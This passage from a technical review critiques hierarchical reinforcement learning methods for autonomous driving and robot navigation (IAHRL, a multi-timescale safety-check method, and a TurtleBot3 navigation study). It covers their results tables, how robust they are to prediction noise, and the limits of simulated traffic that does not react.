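| Five-way intersection | 97 / 3 | 95 / 4 | 83 / 17 | 57 / 31 |
| Roundabout | 98 / 1 | 86 / 12 | 39 / 52 | 21 / 64 |
| Lane change | 100 / 0 | 81 / 19 | 58 / 42 | – |

At the intersections, random manoeuvres succeeded about 80% of the time, so the hand-designed planner accounts for much of the performance there. Learning when to go mattered far more in the roundabout and the lane change. IAHRL was also faster than H-CtRL in the roundabout, taking 526 steps on average compared with 749 for H-CtRL, which tended to wait until the roundabout was empty.

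The collision rate includes episodes in which the car failed to keep a safe distance. Lee and colleagues say that most of IAHRL's failures at intersections and the roundabout happened after other vehicles had crashed into each other and blocked the route. The agent approached slowly but stopped too close to the wreck.

IAHRL depends on its predictions of where others will go, much as ITES depends on its world model. When Lee and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the predicted positions at the five-way intersection, the collision rate rose from 3% to 11%. With a standard deviation of 1, it was 22%. They call the method robust because success stayed at 86% or above until the noise reached its highest level, but even the smallest disturbance nearly quadrupled collisions, which is a large change. Random noise is also a mild test, since it shifts positions but doesn't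 simulate mistakes about what another driver intends, such as predicting that a car will turn off when it actually goes straight on.

The high-level policy keeps each manoeuvre it chooses for 30 steps. The planner updates the path at every step, so the car can slow down for a vehicle ahead, but it can't switch from going to waiting until the 30 steps are over. Lee and colleagues leave learned stopping rules to future work.

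### Safety checks at two speeds

In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) combine early termination with safety corrections at both levels. Every second, the high-level policy chooses a lane and a target point in it, and the agent draws a smooth path to that point. Every tenth of a second, the low-level policy chooses the steering angle and acceleration. Both policies learn together.

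The safety checks use a risk score for the path. Each surrounding vehicle has a risk field that fades with distance. The agent takes the highest risk from any vehicle at each point on the path, then averages these values, giving more weight to points near the car. As with ITES's imagined rollouts, an average can hide one very dangerous point among many safe ones. The formula also gives the target point a weight of zero.

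If the score for a new path reaches a threshold, the high-level policy considers its best target in each available lane. Among the targets that score below the threshold, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If there are none, it picks the one with the lowest risk.

If the score reaches the threshold while the car is following the path, the agent compares the low-level policy's action with a cautious alternative from standard rules for following cars and paths. It chooses the one its critic rates higher. That can still be the original action, so this step doesn't guarantee less risk.

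The agent also drops the path and gets a new one from the high-level policy. In the two-second example, the merging car could abandon the gap within a tenth of a second of the score reaching the threshold. The agent stops early only if the path's score was below the threshold when the agent chose it. If every option was risky from the start, the agent keeps the least risky one for up to a second, even if a safer lane opens up.

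Jin and colleagues trained the agents in Highway-Env, a motorway simulator, and tested them there and on HighD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic. The comparison methods included Skill-Critic and MHRL-I, which also make decisions at two timescales, and PPO, a standard single-level algorithm. The table gives the average speed in metres per second and the collision rate.

| Method | Simulator | HighD |
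|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.6 / 0.03% | 16.1 / 0.02% |
| Without the safety checks | 12.7 / 0.07% | 16.2 / 0.05% |
| MHRL-I | 11.0 / 0.09% | 14.1 / 0.08% |
| Skill-Critic | 11.2 / 0.11% | 14.8 / 0.05% |
| PPO | 8.9 / 0.01% | 10.2 / 0.02% |

The safety checks more than halved the collision rate and barely affected speed. Jin and colleagues tested all the checks together, so the results don't show how much early termination contributes.

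PPO had the lowest collision rate in the simulator and tied for the lowest on HighD. Jin and colleagues exclude it from their safety comparison because it was too conservative, and on that basis claim a 66.7% reduction in collisions in the simulator. PPO was cautious, but it still drove at 70% of the full method's speed and changed lanes about once per episode, compared with eight times for the full method. The hierarchy's clear advantage is speed, and these results give no reason to prefer it if collisions are the main concern.

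The collision rates are also hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues ran 100 test episodes, so a rate of 0.03% can't be the share of episodes with a collision. If it is the share of 0.1-second time steps, the full method collided about once every five and a half minutes, which would be far too often for a real car.

### Drivers who react, and tests on a real robot

A merging car changes what other drivers do, and most of these tests represent that poorly. The obstacles in OASIS don't react to the robot. In Highway-Env, other cars follow fixed rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes, so an agent can learn to cut in because the simulated driver behind reliably brakes. A real driver might be looking at a phone and not brake in time.

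Recorded traffic moves realistically, but if a test only replays it, the other cars don't respond to the agent. When the agent merges, a replayed car may hit it from behind where a real driver would have made room. Jin and colleagues don't say whether the cars in their HighD test could react. If they couldn't, the result shows how well the agent fits into traffic that doesn't react to it.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation with Congestion Estimation*, went beyond simulation and tested their method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The high-level policy picks subgoals within range of the robot's laser scanner. The low-level policy, trained with the constrained algorithm CPO, avoids obstacles and pedestrians on the way. The robot asks for its next subgoal when it comes within a certain distance of the current one:

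$$d_u=\min\big(2,\;\max(0.5,\;0.25\,C+0.25)\big)$$

*C* measures congestion and rises as the scanner's readings get shorter. With obstacles 1 metre away on all sides, the robot requests a new subgoal when it is 0.65 metres from the current one. With obstacles half a metre away, it does so at 0.93 metres. Gao and colleagues warn that a large switching distance in crowded places can make the robot freeze or wander, yet their formula increases the distance as congestion rises.

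The rule depends on how close the robot is to its subgoal, so it doesn't respond if a pedestrian stops on the subgoal while the robot is still far away. The robot then keeps the subgoal until a 30-second limit forces a new choice, and the low-level policy alone has to prevent a collision. In simulation, the robot avoided collisions among a few pedestrians but sometimes collided in dense crowds.

Gao and colleagues report that the method generalised well to the physical robot. This is useful evidence that a hierarchy trained in simulation can work with real sensors and motors. It is much weaker evidence about traffic, because a small, slow robot can stop almost immediately, unlike a car at speed.
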